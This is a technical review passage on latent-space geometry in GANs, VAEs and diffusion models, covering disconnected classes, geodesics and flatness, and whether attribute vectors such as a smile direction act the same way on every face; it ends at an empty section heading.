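Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ask whether a picture of a bird can change continuously into a picture of a cat without passing through images that are neither. If it cannot, the realistic images form separate groups, and a continuous generator cannot reproduce them exactly. A Gaussian or uniform latent space is connected, meaning a path joins any two codes, and a continuous function maps a connected space to a connected set of images. A generator that can produce both birds and cats must therefore also produce images in between.

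Khayatkhoei and colleagues illustrate this with data that take only two values, −2 and +2. The generator receives a number z, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and has to produce both values. Because it is continuous, it must also produce every value in between. If its slope is at most L, crossing from one value to the other takes up at least 4/L of an interval of length 2, so at least 2/L of its outputs are wrong. This minimum is 20% for a slope limit of 10 and 2% for a limit of 100. The generator could avoid all errors by producing only one of the two values, but it would then leave out part of the data, which is a common failure of GANs.

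Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, proved a similar limit for Gaussian latent spaces of any dimension. Suppose two equally common classes lie at a distance D from each other, and the generator has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Codes for one class must then be at least D/L away from codes for the other, which leaves a strip of codes that belong to neither. If the generator produces both classes equally often, its precision p, the share of its images that are realistic, satisfies

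p + D/(√(2π) · L) · exp(−½ · Φ⁻¹(p/2)²) ≤ 1

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. For D/L = 1, the precision is at most about 64%, and for D/L = 0.1, about 96%. With more classes there are more borders between them, and Tanielian and colleagues show that the limit falls towards zero as the number of classes grows, if D and L stay the same.

When the classes are truly separate, a generator has to trade off gradual transitions against realistic images. Methods for stabilising GAN training often limit how sharply the network's output can change with its input, which favours gradual transitions. One remedy is to use several generators, as Khayatkhoei and colleagues did, so that each can learn a separate group of images. It is then impossible to interpolate between images from different generators, though switching generators still changes the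 class.

Smiles do not raise this difficulty, because half-smiles exist. A path from a neutral face to a smiling one can pass through only realistic photographs, and so can a path from a room without a window to a room with one. How plausible an interpolation between two classes looks therefore depends partly on the classes. The same decoder might give poor transitions between birds and cats even though its latent space is just as linear.

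### Abrupt changes of class

Some recent models have abrupt transitions between classes. In *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder*, Yue, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder whose codes all lie on a sphere. During training they added large amounts of noise to the codes, projected them back onto the sphere, and required the decoder to restore the original image. This spreads the images over the sphere, so a random point also decodes to a realistic image.

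Yue and colleagues trained one version on about 16,000 pictures of animal faces, without class labels, and interpolated between four random codes arranged as the corners of a square. The image started as a cheetah and changed suddenly into a cat along one side and into a dog along another. They consider such sudden changes necessary for a reliable generator, because with a slower transition random codes would often produce hybrids of cheetah and dog, which do not occur in the data. They contrast this with GANs, whose slower transitions often produce distorted objects.

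The training loss includes a term that rewards similar images from nearby codes, but this does not prevent sudden changes between classes. The generation procedure may have made these changes sharper, because each picture went through four rounds of decoding, with the encoder processing the result between rounds. Yue and colleagues find that such repetition turns unrealistic composites into coherent images, so a hybrid from the first round could have become a clear cat or dog by the last.

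The spherical shape alone doesn't explain the jumps. *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* (2026) also uses a spherical latent space, but in an interpolation it shows between two unrelated scenes, the predicted depth map changes fairly smoothly. The paper describes this as a sign that the latent space is "meaningful and informative". The depth map may change more smoothly because it records distances, which have sensible intermediate values, whereas there is no animal halfway between a cheetah and a dog.

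Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, found much sharper changes in a version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. They chose three random noise vectors and generated 60,000 images from points on the plane through them, always with the same prompt. They rescaled each point to keep it in the typical region, so the loss of length could not have caused the sharp changes. They repeated this with two other sets of vectors. They estimated how quickly the output changes at each point of the plane, using CLIP to measure how much the images differed.

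The plane consists of regions that Lobashev and colleagues call phases, by analogy with phases of matter. Within a phase, images change gradually and the shortest paths are nearly straight. At the boundaries, the output changes abruptly. When they magnified one boundary, they found images of a mountain and a lion mixed together in a fractal pattern, which looked similar at every scale. Changing the coordinates by 10⁻⁵ was enough to switch from one to the other, and the pattern continued down to about 10⁻⁸, the limit of the computer's number format. Even a row of 100,000 images from one noise vector to another could show a jump at such a boundary.

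They explain the jumps with a simplified case, in which the data form two clusters at −1 and +1, each with standard deviation σ, and the noise is a standard Gaussian. A starting point just below 0 ends up in one cluster and a point just above 0 in the other. The rate at which the process pulls two such points apart is

λ = (β/2) · (1 + (1 − σ²)/σ⁴)

where β sets the speed of the process. When σ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, λ rises from 6.5β to about 4,950β. The more compact the classes are, the more violently the model has to separate neighbouring codes, much as a GAN's generator has to become steeper to avoid producing images between its classes.

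The phases depend on how one measures the difference between images. When Lobashev and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network that predicts a point's coordinates from the pixels of its image, the map was smooth. CLIP responds to content, so the sharp boundaries are changes in what the picture shows, which makes CLIP the relevant measure for a change of class. As with SVG, however, the points were starting noise rather than encodings of images, so we can't infer from this result how jagged the boundary between smiles and frowns is in a VAE.

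Adding a constant vector can still change the class reliably when the boundary is abrupt. Suppose a decoder draws a dog whenever the first coordinate of the code is positive and a cat whenever it is negative, with a near-instant change at zero. Interpolations between cats and dogs would then switch suddenly from one animal to the other. But the latent boundary is a hyperplane, and under a Gaussian prior, adding 4 to the first coordinate turns all but about one in 16,000 cats into dogs. By contrast, the decoder that sets a mouth's curve to z₁z₂ produces gradual changes along every line, but its difference vector fails for half of all smiles.

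## Flatness: whether straight latent lines are shortest paths

Images decoded along a straight latent line can change smoothly and still take a detour, for instance when the line between two similar faces passes through a third that resembles neither. A flat latent space avoids such detours because its straight lines decode to nearly the shortest paths. Researchers can measure flatness, and a VAE trained on CelebA, the dataset used in the smile experiment, seems to be fairly close to flat. However, even a perfectly flat latent space can have a class boundary that no constant vector reliably moves encodings across.

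### The length of a decoded path

To compare two paths, we need to know how much the image changes along each. Suppose a path is at the code z(t) at time t, with t running from 0 to 1. The decoder's Jacobian J lists how fast each pixel value changes with each coordinate of the code. For the VAE in the smile experiment, it has 12,288 rows, one for each pixel value, and 200 columns. A small step dz changes the image by about J dz, and the size of this change is

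‖J dz‖ = √(dzᵀ JᵀJ dz)

Adding up the changes gives the length of the decoded path:

length = ∫₀¹ √(z′(t)ᵀ M z′(t)) dt, where M = JᵀJ at the code z(t)

The matrix M is the metric. Its diagonal entries are the squared speeds at which the image changes along each latent coordinate. Suppose there are two coordinates, and M has 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of length 1 along the first coordinate then changes the image by 3, a step of length 1 along the second changes it by 1, and the step (1, 1) changes it by √10, or about 3.2.

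If M is the same at every code, straight lines are shortest paths, even if M's entries differ greatly from one another. In the example, after the first axis is stretched by a factor of 3, decoded length equals ordinary length, and straight lines remain straight. If M varies from place to place, a detour through a region where the image changes slowly can have a shorter decoded length than the straight line, just as a road around a hill can be shorter than the path over the top.

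### Geodesics and curvature

A geodesic is a path that no small adjustment can shorten. To find one, Shao and colleagues replace the continuous path with a chain of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T and minimise its energy:

E = (T/2) · Σᵢ ‖g(zᵢ₊₁) − g(zᵢ)‖²

where g is the decoder. Because the energy squares the steps, minimising it also makes them equal in size. The chain starts as a straight line, and its two ends stay fixed. Each update pulls every image in between towards the midpoint of its two neighbours, as far as the decoder's range of images allows. This method can miss a much shorter route that lies far from the starting line, so comparisons of this kind may understate how much longer the straight line is.

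Curvature measures how much distances on a surface differ from distances on a plane. A rolled-up sheet of paper is still flat in this sense because rolling does not stretch it, so a straight line drawn on it keeps its length and remains a geodesic. The decoder g(z) = (cos z₁, sin z₁, z₂) rolls up the latent plane in this way, and its metric is the identity matrix at every code. Flattening any piece of a sphere stretches or tears it, so a sphere is curved.

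Straight latent lines are not always shortest paths, even when the decoded surface has zero curvature. The decoder g(z) = (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) covers an ordinary plane but bends the latent line z₂ = 0 into a parabola. Straight lines in the coordinates can also correspond to shortest paths on a curved surface, as in the gnomonic projection, which maps half a globe so that every great circle is a straight line. Shao and colleagues conclude from low curvature that straight latent lines are close to geodesics, but this also depends on how the decoder lays out the coordinates. The most direct test is therefore to compare the length of the decoded line with that of the geodesic.

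### A saddle, faces and house numbers

Shao and colleagues first tested their method on a known curved surface, the saddle c = a² − b². They drew a and b from standard normal distributions and trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on 50,000 points from the saddle. They then connected the points (−3, −3, 0) and (3, −3, 0). The geodesic on the learned surface was about 35% shorter than the decoded straight latent line.

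The shape of the saddle explains why. If the latent coordinates were a and b, the straight line would drop 9 units into the valley and climb back out, a distance of about 19.5. A path through the centre would stay level and be only about 8.5 long. The endpoints are extreme, though. Only about six of the 50,000 training points should lie that far from the centre, so the VAE had little data to learn the surface there.

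Shao and colleagues also trained VAEs with 32 latent coordinates on two sets of real images, cropped CelebA faces and SVHN's photographed house numbers. The geodesics were again shorter than the straight lines, but the difference was much less pronounced than on the saddle. For groups of 100 faces with the same hair colour and mouth position, they also compared the ordinary mean of the codes with the point that had the smallest total squared geodesic distance to the group. The two decoded averages looked similar, with subtle differences, particularly in colour.

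They then asked which distance better groups images with the same label. Their score is 1 minus the share of all squared distances that falls between images in the same group, so a higher score means tighter groups:

| Dataset | Groups | Geodesic distance | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 4 groups of 100 faces | 0.778 | 0.764 |
| SVHN | 10 groups of 50 digits | 0.9025 | 0.9021 |

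These scores look high mainly because most pairs of images belong to different groups. Random labels would give about 0.752 for the faces and 0.9018 for the digits. On SVHN, neither distance groups the digits much better than chance. On CelebA, the geodesic score exceeds chance by 0.026 and the other score by 0.012, a larger relative difference than between the raw scores.

The scores are also weak evidence about flatness, because the second distance is the plain distance between two codes, not the decoded length of the line between them. If the decoder were more sensitive to some coordinates than to others, and these sensitivities were the same throughout the latent space, every straight line would be a shortest path. The two distances would still differ.

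Shao and colleagues also applied multidimensional scaling, which tries to reconstruct points from their distances, to the geodesic distances between the 400 faces. If the points fit into an ordinary flat space, all the eigenvalues the method computes are zero or positive. They found some negative eigenvalues, but these were very small compared with the positive ones. This is good evidence of low curvature, at least for distances between faces in this sample.

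Their last experiment is the closest to adding a smile vector. They took the average blond face with a closed mouth and the average one with an open mouth, and applied the difference between them to a third face in two ways. The linear version added the difference between the two codes to the third face's code. The geodesic version took the starting direction of the shortest path between the two averages, carried it along the surface to the third face, and followed a geodesic from there for the same distance. They repeated this with a change from black hair to blond.

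In a curved space, the result of carrying a direction depends on the route. An arrow carried from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it and back to the pole arrives turned by 90 degrees. In a flat space with straight coordinates, carrying a direction leaves it unchanged, so the two methods give the same result. For the faces, they gave nearly the same pictures, but this shows only that the methods agree. Shao and colleagues did not count how often either one opened the mouth, and both could fail on the same face.

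### Uneven and curved latent spaces

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) found larger departures from flatness. Their paper, *Latent Space Oddity*, argues that straight-line distances between codes can be thoroughly misleading. The researchers grouped the codes of handwritten digits with k-means, a standard clustering method, using either straight-line or geodesic distances. Geodesic distances raised the accuracy score from 77.6% to 94.3% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, from 77.8% to 89.5% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 64.9% to 81.1% for 5, 6 and 9.

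This gain is far larger than the one on CelebA, but Arvanitidis and colleagues also measured length differently. Their decoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel, and both contribute to the metric:

M = JμᵀJμ + JσᵀJσ

Here Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the two outputs. The second term is large where the decoder's uncertainty changes quickly. Ordinary networks estimate this uncertainty poorly away from the training codes, so Arvanitidis and colleagues designed a network whose σ grows with distance from those codes. The second term then makes paths through empty regions longer, so the shortest paths follow the data. Shao and colleagues used only the mean output, so their metric lacks this term.

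In *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, Michelis and Becker (2021) trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on the handwritten digits 2, 4, 5 and 7. They took a step from each of 1,000 random codes in the direction in which the output changes fastest, then looked for a curve shorter than the straight line between the same endpoints. The curves they found were 10.2% shorter on average.

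They describe this as the expected worst case, but a detour from the same codes could save more in a direction other than that of fastest change. The search also did not always find the shortest curve. On the other hand, their metric included the decoder's uncertainty, so part of the saving may come from avoiding uncertain regions rather than from smaller changes in the image.

The results differ for GANs that generate larger images. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) computed the metric at random codes in several GANs. They measured image differences with LPIPS, which approximates human judgements of similarity by comparing the responses of a pretrained image network. In every GAN, the image changed strongly along a few directions and hardly at all along most. The metric's eigenvalues, which are the squared speeds at which the image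 changes, ranged over 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. If one eigenvalue is a million times another, the image changes a thousand times as fast in the first direction as in the second.

In a study with 185 participants, 48.5% reported seeing any change along the least sensitive directions, compared with 93.5% along the most sensitive ones. This difference is easy to miss when testing random directions, because each mixes sensitive and insensitive directions, so most change the image at a similar rate.

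An uneven space is still flat if its metric is the same at every code, and Wang and Ponce found the metric fairly consistent. They measured how sensitive the image was to the same directions at different codes, and correlated the results on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was 0.934 in BigGAN, a model that generates many kinds of objects, and between 0.92 and 0.99 in DCGAN-type GANs, the design whose interpolations Creswell and colleagues cite. In StyleGAN, it was 0.64 to 0.73 for the random input codes and 0.87 to 0.89 for the codes the network first transforms them into.

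These correlations only partly support flatness. If every sensitivity doubled from one region to the next, the correlation would still be 1, but a detour through the less sensitive region could be shorter than the straight line. Because the eigenvalues differ by many orders of magnitude, a logarithmic correlation also barely reflects smaller changes that could bend the shortest paths. Michelis and Becker contrast their digit VAE with these GANs because the VAE's most sensitive direction varied across the latent space.

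### Why the measurements disagree

The number of latent coordinates is one likely cause. In *Metrics for Deep Generative Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2018) point out that training fills the latent space without gaps, so codes of unrelated digits end up side by side. When all ten digits share a two-dimensional latent space, a straight line from one digit to another often crosses the regions of several others, with an abrupt change at each boundary.

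In an example with two latent coordinates, the straight line crossed four classes and had a length of 74.3. The geodesic crossed two and had a length of 62.9, about 15% shorter. With 32 coordinates there are many more ways to place two classes next to each other, so straight lines may cross fewer unrelated digits. This is plausible, but none of these experiments changed only the number of coordinates.

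The data matters too, since the saddle was curved by design. Having separate digit classes rather than continuously varying faces does not by itself explain the detours in the two-dimensional models, because SVHN also consists of ten digits and its straight lines were close to geodesics in the 32-dimensional VAE.

A newer autoencoder with 32 coordinates shows that part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small difference. In *Learning a Latent Pulse Shape Interface for Photoinjector Laser Systems*, Klemps, Ilia and colleagues (2026) encoded the shapes of laser pulses used to release electrons in particle accelerators. For 500 random pairs of codes, they divided the length of the decoded path by the direct distance between the two pulses. The ratio averaged 1.144 for straight lines and 1.008 for optimised paths.

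The optimised paths were about 12% shorter, a slightly larger reduction than the 10.2% Michelis and Becker found. Michelis and Becker consider their reduction significant enough to take into account, whereas Klemps and colleagues call straight lines nearly optimal because the improvement is small relative to the computing time it takes. Both judgements are reasonable for their purposes, so "nearly shortest" has no fixed meaning.

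Length is also insensitive to shallow bends, so two paths of nearly the same length can pass through noticeably different images. A shallow arc that bulges sideways by h over a distance L is longer than the straight route by a fraction of about 8h²/(3L²). An excess of 12% therefore allows a bulge of about a fifth of L, and an excess of 1% allows one of about 6% of L.

The third cause is the choice of distance between images. Klemps and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the light in one pulse would have to move in time to produce the other. Under this distance, the shortest path between an early peak and a late one is a single peak that moves steadily. If the distance instead compares brightness at each moment, as pixel distance does at each pixel of an image, the shortest path is a fade in which the early peak shrinks while the late one grows. The same latent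 line can therefore be close to the shortest path under one distance and far from it under the other.

Michelis and Becker also measured length using the output of a digit classifier instead of the image. The shortest paths then skipped several digits that the other paths had passed through. So whether a latent space is flat depends on the distance chosen, and a space that is flat when distance is measured in pixels may not be flat when it is measured by content.

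### Short paths and realistic images

A shortest path is not always a better interpolation. Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder with two latent coordinates on small images of a pendulum that differed only in its angle and in added noise. We would expect the best path between two positions to pass through the angles in between, but under the ordinary metric, the straight line could be shorter than the path that followed the real images. They had to smooth the metric heavily before the geodesics followed the pendulum's rotation. With the smoothed metric, the geodesics averaged 0.319 in length and the straight lines 0.820, but most of this gap may be due to the smoothing.

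Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, compared four kinds of paths between images generated by StyleGAN2. Images in the middle of straight lines had distorted textures and unnatural shapes, and some belonged to no clear class. Geodesics based on pixel distance produced incoherent blends of the two endpoints. Those based on the features of an ordinary image classifier looked better, though some images still faded or changed class suddenly. The smoothest paths came from the features of a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples.

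This comparison suggests that straight lines can be far from the best paths in a powerful GAN, even though they look good in a small VAE. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures. Zaher and colleagues do not report how much longer the straight lines were under any of the distances, so there is no figure to compare with Michelis and Becker's 10.2%.

Rygaard, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models*, address the problem of short but unrealistic paths by adding a penalty to a path's energy wherever the model assigns the data a low likelihood. The penalty pushes the path towards likely data, and a weight sets the balance between a short path and a likely one.

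Rygaard and colleagues tested this on a diffusion model by interpolating between images of animals. They used two related standard measures of realism, both of which give lower scores to more realistic images. Straight lines between noise vectors did worst on the Fréchet inception distance, scoring 200.6 against 172.7 for the new method. They did best on the kernel inception distance, scoring 0.08 against 0.11, although each figure had an uncertainty of 0.04. The researchers see no major difference in realism between the methods.

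The choice of geometry had a clearer effect on averages. The average of the same ten images was a black cat under spherical geometry and a tabby under their own geometry. Shao and colleagues had found only subtle differences between averages in their VAEs. The effect of geometry on averages matters for editing because researchers often build constant vectors from the averages of two groups. But the diffusion averages were computed from starting noise, which may be more sensitive to small changes than VAE codes.

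### Flatness and changes of class

A method that ignores curvature can still change an image's class reliably. Zaher and colleagues tested several methods that search for a new latent code for each image. On animal faces from StyleGAN2, two methods that treat the latent space as flat changed the predicted class in 98% and 92% of cases, compared with 95% for the method based on perceptual geodesics.

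The choice of geometry made more difference to whether the animal itself changed. Zaher and colleagues scored how well each edited image fitted among real images of the target class, counting a positive score as success. The two flat methods averaged −0.48 and −0.14, and the geodesic method averaged 0.74. The score probably favours the geodesic method, because it uses the same kind of robust features that the method optimises. Still, the examples suggest that many of the flat methods' edits fooled the classifier without producing the target animal.

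A small example shows the limits of flatness when adding a constant vector to a code. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the decoder sets their brightness, relative to medium grey, to z₁ and z₂. The metric is the identity matrix everywhere, so every straight line is a shortest path. A classifier labels the image "plain" if z₁² + z₂² is less than 1.39 and "patterned" otherwise. Under a Gaussian prior, each class contains half of all codes, and the latent boundary is a circle.

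A long enough vector turns nearly every plain image into a patterned one. But no constant vector works well for turning patterned images into plain ones, because patterned codes surround the circle and would have to move inwards from all sides. If a vector brings the code z inside the circle, it cannot also bring in the opposite code, −z, so it fails on at least half of the patterned images, even though the space is perfectly flat.

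The saddle is the reverse case. Suppose the decoder maps (z₁, z₂) to the three values z₁, z₂ and z₁² − z₂², and the class depends only on whether the first value is positive. The latent boundary is then the straight line z₁ = 0, and adding 3 to z₁ changes the class of about 99.7% of the codes with negative z₁. Yet after decoding, the straight line from (−3, −3) to (3, −3) is more than twice as long as the route through (0, 0).

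## Shared directions: whether the same vector makes the same change everywhere

In the saddle example, adding 3 to z₁ raises the first decoded value by exactly 3 for any starting code, so this vector is a shared direction. Since 2015, researchers have published many pictures in which one vector adds a smile or glasses to several faces, but they have rarely measured how much its effect varies from face to face.

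### What a shared direction requires

Let g be the decoder and s a score for how strongly an image shows some attribute, such as a smile. A vector v is a shared direction for that attribute if

s(g(z + v)) − s(g(z)) ≈ c

with the same c for nearly every code z in the typical region.

A smooth path only requires the score to change gradually between z and z + v for one particular z. For example, if the decoder sets a mouth's curve to z₁z₂, moving along the vector (−2, 0) always changes the curve gradually, but the total change is −2z₂, so the mouth turns down when z₂ is positive and up when z₂ is negative.

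Premise 4 generalizes from one face to many, so it assumes that the vector affects them similarly. Even if it does, the effect must be large enough to move each face across the class boundary. If the boundary is at a score of 0 and the vector adds 2, a face at −1 crosses it and a face at −3 does not.

A high flip rate does not prove that a direction is shared. A vector that raises some scores by 5 and others by 50 could change the class of every face. The confidences in the smile experiment would hide such differences, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), is a better score because it has no upper limit. Logits of 4 and 8 correspond to confidences of 0.982 and 0.9997, which look nearly the same although the second face is twice as far past the boundary.

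A vector can have the same effect everywhere even if the class boundary is curved. If the smile score is z₁ + z₂², adding 1 to z₁ raises the score by 1 everywhere, but the boundary is a parabola.

### Arithmetic with a few faces

Radford and colleagues borrowed their test from research on word vectors, in which "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gives a vector closest to that of "Queen". For each of three visual concepts, they averaged the codes of three example faces. They subtracted the second average from the first, added the third, and decoded the result and eight nearby codes. The pictures combined the concepts as intended, whereas the same arithmetic on pixels gave a noisy overlap of faces.

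All nine pictures in such a set come from one small neighbourhood of the latent space, so they show that the vector works there but give little evidence about whether it works from other starting codes.

Averaging three examples per concept removes unrelated differences, but it also shortens the result. If the codes are independent and centred on zero, A − B + C is about √3 times as long as a typical code, and replacing each code with an average of three brings it back to the typical length. The pictures made from single examples may therefore have been unstable partly because their codes were outside the typical region. Rescaling those codes to the typical length would have separated this effect from that of unrelated differences.

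Another experiment by Radford and colleagues is closer to the definition. They built a "turn" vector from averaged faces looking left and right, then added different amounts of it to random faces. They write that this "reliably" changed the pose, but they show examples without giving a success rate. *Generate Identity-Preserving Faces by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) similarly closes a woman's open mouth by adding the difference between other people's codes, and it also averages several images for stability.

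With so few examples, much of the vector is due to chance. The difference between two averages, each taken over n independent codes, has a random part about √(2/n) times as long as a typical code. That is 82% of a typical code's length for n = 3 and 3% for n = 2,000.

### Averages over labelled classes

Larger averages need labels. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, trained a combination of a VAE and a GAN on CelebA without using its labels. Afterwards they used the labels to compute an attribute vector for each of the dataset's 40 attributes:

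v = mean code of images with the attribute − mean code of images without it

Adding the vector for bangs gave each face bangs that matched its own hair in colour and texture. The same direction in latent space can therefore change the pixels of different faces in different ways. Larsen and colleagues judged the results by eye and called them "not perfect".

*Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) applies this method to 2,000 smiling and 2,000 unsmiling faces. In its example, a man's face smoothly takes on a smile as the share of the vector added rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The example again doesn't show how often the method works.

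We can compute a difference of means in any latent space, so an attribute vector is no evidence that the direction is shared. With the z₁z₂ decoder and a Gaussian prior, the mean codes for smiles and frowns are both at the origin, so the attribute vector is zero even though the decoder can produce every kind of mouth.

Attribute vectors also pick up whatever else differs between the two groups. White found that removing smiles made faces look more male. The cause was an imbalance in CelebA, where 35% of smiling faces carry the label "male", compared with 48% of unsmiling ones. If each attribute shifts the codes by its own fixed vector, the difference of means is

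v = v_smile + (0.35 − 0.48) · v_male = v_smile − 0.13 · v_male

Subtracting v therefore also adds 13% of the male vector. When White duplicated images to balance the groups, the unwanted change disappeared from the example shown.

Smiles and open mouths overlap much more. About 75% of smiling faces in CelebA have an open mouth, compared with 23% of unsmiling ones, so by the same calculation the uncorrected smile vector contains about half of the open-mouth vector. After balancing these labels too, White could vary the two attributes separately.

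A vector based on CelebA's blur labels also brightened faces when used to sharpen them, probably because people were more likely to label dark photographs as blurry. White avoided human labels by blurring copies of the training images and subtracting the mean code of the originals from that of the copies. Each copy differs from its original only in blur, so other attributes cancel out.

White also reports measured rates, but for recognising attributes rather than changing them. Scoring each face by the dot product of its code with the smile vector classified 87% of faces correctly in a VAE and 68% in a GAN with an encoder. Labelling every face as unsmiling would be correct about 52% of the time. White's pictures of faces moving along a smile vector come from that same GAN, so a vector can produce good-looking edits even when it is a mediocre classifier.

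### Directions found without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of codes varies most, without using labels. GANSpace, a 2020 method by Härkönen and colleagues, used these directions as controls for existing GANs and applied each one only at suitable layers of the generator, according to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023).

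Unlike the training of the smile vector, a search of this kind cannot exploit a classifier's quirks. However, people then look through the components and name the ones with a recognisable effect, so a display of the best directions doesn't show how many others had no consistent meaning.

*On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks* (2019) examines how far such changes can go. It compares straight latent paths with curved ones, where a neural network computes each code from the previous one. If the right direction varied greatly from code to code, the curved paths should have worked better. They showed similar trends but made the images less realistic, as measured by a larger increase in Fréchet inception distance. This favours a constant direction, though a poorly trained network could also explain the result.

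On both kinds of path, how much an image could change depended on how much the training images varied. The effect c can therefore be roughly constant only over a limited range. Near the edge of what the generator has learned to produce, another step in the same direction must either change the image less or make it less realistic.

### Measuring linearity directly

In 2022, Karmali, Parihar and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Semantic Regularization of Latent Spaces in StyleGANs*, introduced the Attribute Linearity Score (ALS), noting that the field had no established metric for this kind of linearity. They took two latent codes, w₀ and w₁, decoded evenly spaced points between them, and recorded a classifier's logit C for each image. If the attribute changes linearly, the logit should follow a straight line between its two end values. The score averages the squared deviation from that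 line over all points and attributes:

ALS = average of [C(w_t) − (1 − t) · C(w₀) − t · C(w₁)]²

A score of 0 means perfect linearity. Karmali and colleagues applied the measure to StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN they trained on 10,000 photographs of faces. They also tested a version with a regulariser, an extra training term that aligns the generator's internal features with those of a pretrained vision network.

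| Attribute | StyleGAN2-ADA | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.38 | 1.12 |
| Smile | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| Age | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Hair | 1.96 | 1.87 |
| Bangs | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Beard | 1.60 | 1.16 |
| Mean | 1.59 | 1.32 |

The smile score of 1.48 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 1.2 logits, enough to move a classifier's confidence from 0.5 to 0.77. Whether this is large depends on how far the logit moves along the whole line, which the ALS does not take into account. A line between two equally unsmiling faces gets a perfect score of 0 if the logit stays constant along it. Doubling all the logits would also quadruple the score.

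The ALS tests lines between pairs of codes, not one vector added to many codes, but the two are mathematically related. If we add v to two codes, z and z′, the four points form a parallelogram whose diagonals cross at their common midpoint. Let e₁ be the logit's deviation from a straight line at the middle of the diagonal from z to z′ + v, and e₂ the deviation at the middle of the other diagonal, from z′ to z + v. Then

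(effect of v at z) − (effect of v at z′) = 2(e₁ − e₂)

If every deviation were zero, every vector would be a shared direction. With independent deviations of about 1.2 logits, the effects of one vector on two faces would typically differ by about 3.4 logits. This estimate applies to long vectors, because when v is short, the two diagonals almost coincide and their deviations largely cancel. The measured scores are therefore consistent with short edits having similar effects on all faces and long edits having effects that vary between faces.

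The regulariser also made the latent space smoother. Perceptual path length, which measures how much images change over very small latent steps, fell by 23% on the same dataset. Linearity also improved, but unevenly across attributes. The mean ALS fell by 17%, with a fall of 33% for smiles and only about 3% for age.

Karmali and colleagues apply the ALS only to attributes that vary continuously, which excludes accessories such as glasses. This makes sense, because the ALS would count a sudden jump as nonlinear even if one vector put glasses on every face.

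### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

A diffusion model works in many steps, so it is less obvious where to add a vector. The network that removes the noise is often a U-Net, which compresses the noisy image into small feature maps and then expands them. Kwon and colleagues proposed using the smallest maps from all the steps as a latent space, which they called h-space.

Haas and colleagues summarise the claims that, in this space, the same shift has the same effect on different images, a larger shift has a stronger effect, and adding shifts for several attributes changes all of them. The first claim is close to the definition of a shared direction, except that the "vector" is a series of shifts, one for each step.

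In a model trained on CelebA, Haas and colleagues took the difference between the bottleneck features of a smiling and an unsmiling person. When they added a fifth of this difference to another face's features, that face smiled. They also compared the main PCA components with random directions of the same length. The components changed attributes such as pose and gender, while the random directions caused only minor changes and, at larger scales, ruined the image. The smile experiment had no such control, and the evidence in both experiments is visual.

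A third test is more demanding because it derives the shifts from a single face. Haas and colleagues searched for the shifts to which the network's output for that face was most sensitive, and found some that opened or closed the eyes. These shifts had similar effects on other faces, even though the search did not select for this or use averaging to remove the first face's peculiarities. The pictures are good evidence that transfer is possible, but a few successful faces are not enough to estimate how often it fails.

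Results from h-space may not carry over to ordinary latent codes, because h-space features do not fully determine the image. When Haas and colleagues swapped these features between two images, the genders switched but the backgrounds stayed the same. The U-Net has connections that bypass the bottleneck, so shifting the features can leave much of a photograph's individual detail unchanged. This could make a shared direction easier to find in h-space than in a VAE, where a single code has to represent the whole image.

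### Straight lines through the space of prompts

Text-to-image models offer another place to add vectors, the numerical representation of the prompt. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, moved in a straight line between the representations of two prompts, such as "Person" and "Old person", keeping the starting noise fixed. They passed the resulting images through CLIP and checked whether CLIP's representations also followed a straight line. Over 700 such trajectories, the results were far from straight:

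| Measure | Average | Perfectly straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Direct distance divided by path length | 0.17 | 1 |
| Cosine between consecutive steps | −0.47 | 1 |
| Share of variance along the main direction | 0.34 | 1 |

Skierś and colleagues conclude that the paths are highly nonlinear. More specifically, the cosine of −0.47 between consecutive steps suggests that each step partly reverses the one before. On a smooth curve, consecutive steps point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine is close to 1.

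Jitter would produce almost exactly this value. Suppose CLIP's representations follow a straight line, but each is also displaced by a large random amount eᵢ. Two consecutive steps are then roughly e₂ − e₁ and e₃ − e₂. Their average cosine is −0.5 because they share e₂ with opposite signs. Jitter would also lengthen the path with every additional image and so lower the first measure. The numbers may therefore reflect small irregular changes between neighbouring images more than a bend in the overall path.

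The test is also stricter than a shared direction requires, because CLIP's representation covers the whole content of an image and a shared direction concerns only one attribute. A person's apparent age could rise steadily along the line while clothing and background fluctuate. The experiment also did not test whether one vector has the same effect on different images, since each trajectory had its own endpoints.

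Skierś and colleagues also extracted directions from the differences between images generated from the same prompt. Across five concepts, with 2,000 image pairs each, adding such a direction changed the image about three times as much as adding a random vector of the same length, according to a measure of perceived similarity. This result concerns only the size of the change, so a cat that turned black and a cat that turned fluffy could contribute equally to the average.

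### Recent tests of arithmetic

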